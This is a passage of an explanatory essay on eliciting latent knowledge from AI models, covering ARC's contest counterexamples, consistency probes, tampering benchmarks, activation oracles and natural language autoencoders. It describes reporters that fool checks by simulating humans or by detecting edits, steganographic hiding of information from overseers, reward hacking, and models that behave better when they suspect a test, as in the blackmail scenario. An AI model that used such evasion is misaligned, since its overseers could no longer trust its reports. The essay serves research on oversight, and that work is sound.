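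The contest received 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample for each main family. One family relies on pairs of episodes with identical footage, such as the first and last in the table. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so these proposals reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state.

A reporter can earn that reward without translating anything. Suppose a person watching ambiguous footage would put the chance of theft at 10%. The reporter could use an irrelevant part of the predictor's state as a ten-sided die and answer "stolen" whenever the die lands on 1. Its answers would vary, but it would still call 90% of the stolen diamonds safe. In the training episodes people are sure of the answer, so the die doesn't affect the loss.

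Another family of proposals compresses the predictor's state before the reporter receives it. The compressor keeps enough information to answer questions about the vault, but too little for another network to reconstruct the footage. This should rule out a human simulator, which seems to need the footage, unless the compressor does the simulating itself. The compressor could compute what a person would believe after seeing the footage and store only those beliefs. This summary would be enough to answer every training question, and it would take less space than the predictor's representation of the vault because it leaves out everything a person wouldn't understand.

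The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that any compressor could do this in practice, since the simplest version has to list every possible world. It expects a real compressor to translate directly in some places and simulate people in others.

Some entrants proposed a test that resembles the interventions on image generators. They would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the rest of the predictor, and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could pass by checking one fixed part of the state for signs of editing. It would simulate a person if it found none, but otherwise it would treat the edit as a coded instruction about which answer to assume and simulate a person who assumes that answer.

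### A dictionary that makes every label true

Even if someone found a way to rule out human simulators, so that the reporter had to look up its answers in the predictor's variables, the reporter could still use the wrong variables. This is because training rewards any mapping from words to variables under which the teacher's answers are true.

Some wrong dictionaries match the labels by accident. A predictor might have 1,000 yes-or-no variables that are unrelated to the diamond and to each other, each "yes" half the time. Each variable has a 1/16 chance of matching four labels, so about 62 of them do. With ten labels, only about one variable still matches. But the reporter can also combine variables, for example by taking "the diamond is there" to mean that two variables differ. There are nearly 500,000 pairs, and about 490 of them match all ten labels.

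More labels would rule out variables that match the labels by accident, but not a variable that matches them for a reason. For example, a predictor that forecasts how a guard will behave may have a variable that represents what the guard believes. A reporter that reads this variable would translate it faithfully and agree with every label, including the mistaken ones. It would also report that the diamond is safe whenever the guard is fooled. Text generators are especially likely to have variables that represent people's beliefs, because they learn from what people write, and people write what they believe.

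One possible response is to train the reporter on explanations from researchers who have worked out what particular parts of the network do, so that it learns to give answers consistent with the network's structure. But the researchers would need to understand those parts first, and the reporter would copy their mistakes.

### Probes trained on consistency alone

The early experiments all used language models. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels entirely in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and fitted a probe to the model's activations for both. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to each version being true, the loss is

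[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. A probe that swaps true and false gets the same loss, so somebody still has to decide which output means "true".

This probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers. The method seemed to avoid the human simulator, since it never uses a person's judgement of what is true.

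Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the loss doesn't favour truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. It only has to give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A linear probe can do this only if the activations combine the property with the answer in a suitable way, but in practice they often did. When the researchers added one of two random words to each text, the probes often learned to tell the words apart. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned what Alice thought.

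The result for Alice shows the same problem as the guard. A fictional person's beliefs are as consistent as the truth, so consistency doesn't determine which of the two a reporter reads.

### Models that err or tamper on cue

For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets, one of them about a diamond vault, where only they knew what had really happened. Each text comes with several measurements of whether an event occurred, and tampering sometimes makes them all positive when it didn't. A detector has to tell real events from faked ones when all the measurements are positive. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance.

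In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. Researchers can train a probe on prompts without Bob, where the model's answers are right, and then test it on prompts with Bob, where they are wrong. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between the two contexts. For example, if Bob's name lowered the AUC of the model's own answers from 0.95 to 0.45, such a probe would reach about 0.90. On questions harder than those used to train them, the best probes recovered 75% of the difference.

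The correct answer could therefore often be read from the activations even when the model gave a false one. But these models had learned to answer correctly in one context and incorrectly in another, so their training encouraged them to compute the correct answer. In the vault, the predictor's training may not encourage it to track the diamond.

Recent work has moved from planted errors to models that cheat on their tasks. In reward hacking, a model scores well in a way its trainers didn't intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior and probes that detect it in real time. An overseer would most like to know how well such probes detect cheating that a careful person reading the transcript would miss.

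### Asking another model about the activations

A probe answers only the question it was fitted for. In an activation oracle, a language model takes activations as part of its prompt and answers any question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it reads. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the vector v to the oracle's own activations h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

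h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle's training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should take. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. All the answers come from the text that produced the activations, so nobody has to label the activations by hand. For a model with eight billion parameters, training took ten hours on one high-end chip.

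Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on facts that weren't in the text. In one test, based on the game Taboo, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers took activations from conversations in which a user asked for the word and the model didn't reveal it, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another test, a model followed secret instructions that it had decoded from scrambled text. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations.

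The oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets, so its correct answers show generalisation, which more varied training data usually improved. But it was wrong about four secret words in five, and an overseer asking about an unknown secret can't tell which answers are right. Taboo is also a favourable case, because the model has to use the secret word to choose its hints.

Training an oracle further on activations from secret-keeping models doesn't necessarily make it better at finding secrets. *Activation Oracles* used no such training, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained this way. Such an oracle could develop a blind spot for a particular concept.

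### Reconstructing the text instead of reading the state

An oracle could also do well on many tests by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and gives it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It is close to what a human simulator does. An oracle that works this way is right whenever the visible text settles the question, but it provides no information beyond the text.

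*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) explicitly inverts activations into text. One network reconstructs a text from an activation without access to the question, and a separate model answers the question from the reconstruction. This prevents the first network from tailoring the reconstruction to the question. But the more closely the reconstruction matches the original text, the less an overseer who already has that text learns from it.

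Researchers can detect text inversion by giving different models the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three Taboo models built from the same original model. All three received the same message, but the reader gave a different answer for each. The text can't explain the difference, so the reader must have used something else in the activations. An equivalent test for the vault would use two episodes with identical footage but different outcomes that the experimenters know.

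### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

The reader in the Taboo comparison was a natural language autoencoder. Researchers often break activations down with sparse autoencoders, whose components somebody has to label afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder uses English in place of those components. Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. Anthropic's general introduction, *natural language autoencoders*, gives this as the reason for scoring a description by how well another network can rebuild the activation from it.

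Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks together, both starting as copies of the model they were studying:

1. Take the activation h at one token, from a middle-to-late layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Have the first network, the verbaliser, write several descriptions of it.
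3. Have the second network, the reconstructor, turn each description z back into a vector.
4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and train the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²)

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

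Training that started from plain copies was unstable, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each token. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective avoids the labelling problem in the vault because it doesn't depend on people's beliefs about hidden facts, but it also doesn't single out the facts an overseer needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with an activation oracle, where the question determines what the answer covers. If a tampered camera accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the activations, never mentioning tampering lowers the verbaliser's fraction of variance explained (FVE) by at most 0.005.

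The design also closely resembles one that several entrants proposed in the 2022 contest. They wanted to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second model, most often by letting it guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words (steganography). To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the wording seems to contain little hidden information.

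The center also had a harder counterexample, in which the reporter encodes information in a made-up story. Paraphrasing or translating a story preserves its false details, so these tests wouldn't detect such a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. The objective can therefore reward false statements, though this needn't involve a deliberate code. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor identify the dynasty.

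### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as the FVE rose. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about general themes were right more often than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. The reconstructor was only a weak check on any single claim.

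The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text. They couldn't measure errors in claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims an overseer would want. A rule such as "trust what recurs" may work equally well for those claims, but a verbaliser could repeat the same mistake at every token.

Editing descriptions gives some evidence about the model's thinking. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, passed the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

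This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, Claude had to give an odd number, although its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random edit. The edited description didn't name the numbers Claude switched to, so the description probably captured something Claude was using.

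There is also some evidence that descriptions make hidden information easier to extract. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on facts such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. Qwen received either the essay or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

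The two readers in this comparison didn't have equal training, which is the weakness Ghorbani found in probing studies. The verbaliser was trained on many texts paired with activations and might have learned to infer things about their writers. A copy of Qwen tuned to judge the essays directly might do just as well.

Retraining a reader for every new version of a model would take a lot of compute, but it may not always be necessary. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

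### Detecting a suspicion that the model doesn't mention

These tools have come closest to the overseer's problem in safety testing. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, without saying why. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the thought that the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it.

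Nobody can look up whether Claude suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. If false alarms were independent across descriptions, the false alarm rate would be about one in 1,200 descriptions. Awareness was more common in real tests, and rewriting those tests to be more realistic reduced it.

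A verbaliser that responded only to how artificial the text looked would produce the same pattern. The researchers also steered Claude's activations to change its awareness of being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected. This is better evidence that the verbaliser reads the activations, because it doesn't depend on rewriting the test. It still doesn't show how often the verbaliser fails to report Claude's suspicion when it is present.

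In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that tools that translate activations into text are becoming more important because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but as of December 2026 Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

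### What a reader for a video generator would need

These experiments on reporters all used language models. The closest comparison from video is Xie and Alanwar's probe for V-JEPA 2, although that model isn't a generator. The probe was trained on visible balls, which anyone could check, and it missed the balls in closed boxes, where only the experimenters knew the answer.

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders would be harder to build for a video generator than for a language model. Both start from a copy of the model they read, which already represents things in a form it can put into words. A video generator that produces only frames can't write a description, so a separate language model would have to learn to read the generator's activations from scratch.

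The obvious replacement for the summaries used in preliminary training would also have a gap. Captions of the finished frames could serve, but a caption of the table with the trapdoor would mention the box and leave out the ball underneath. The verbaliser would therefore first learn to describe what a viewer sees, as a human simulator does. Training on reconstruction might then teach it to mention the ball, but only if the ball's position affects the activations enough.

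Simulated scenes could supply correct labels, because the simulator records where the ball is whether or not the camera shows it. Researchers could train a reporter on clips where the ball comes back into view and test it on clips where it never does. The Alignment Research Center considered training in simulation as a general remedy but doubted that people could build enough realistic simulations. A reporter might also translate directly in simulated rooms but answer as a person watching would in real ones. The generator may represent real rooms differently, and nobody would have a record of the ball's position to check the reporter's answers against.
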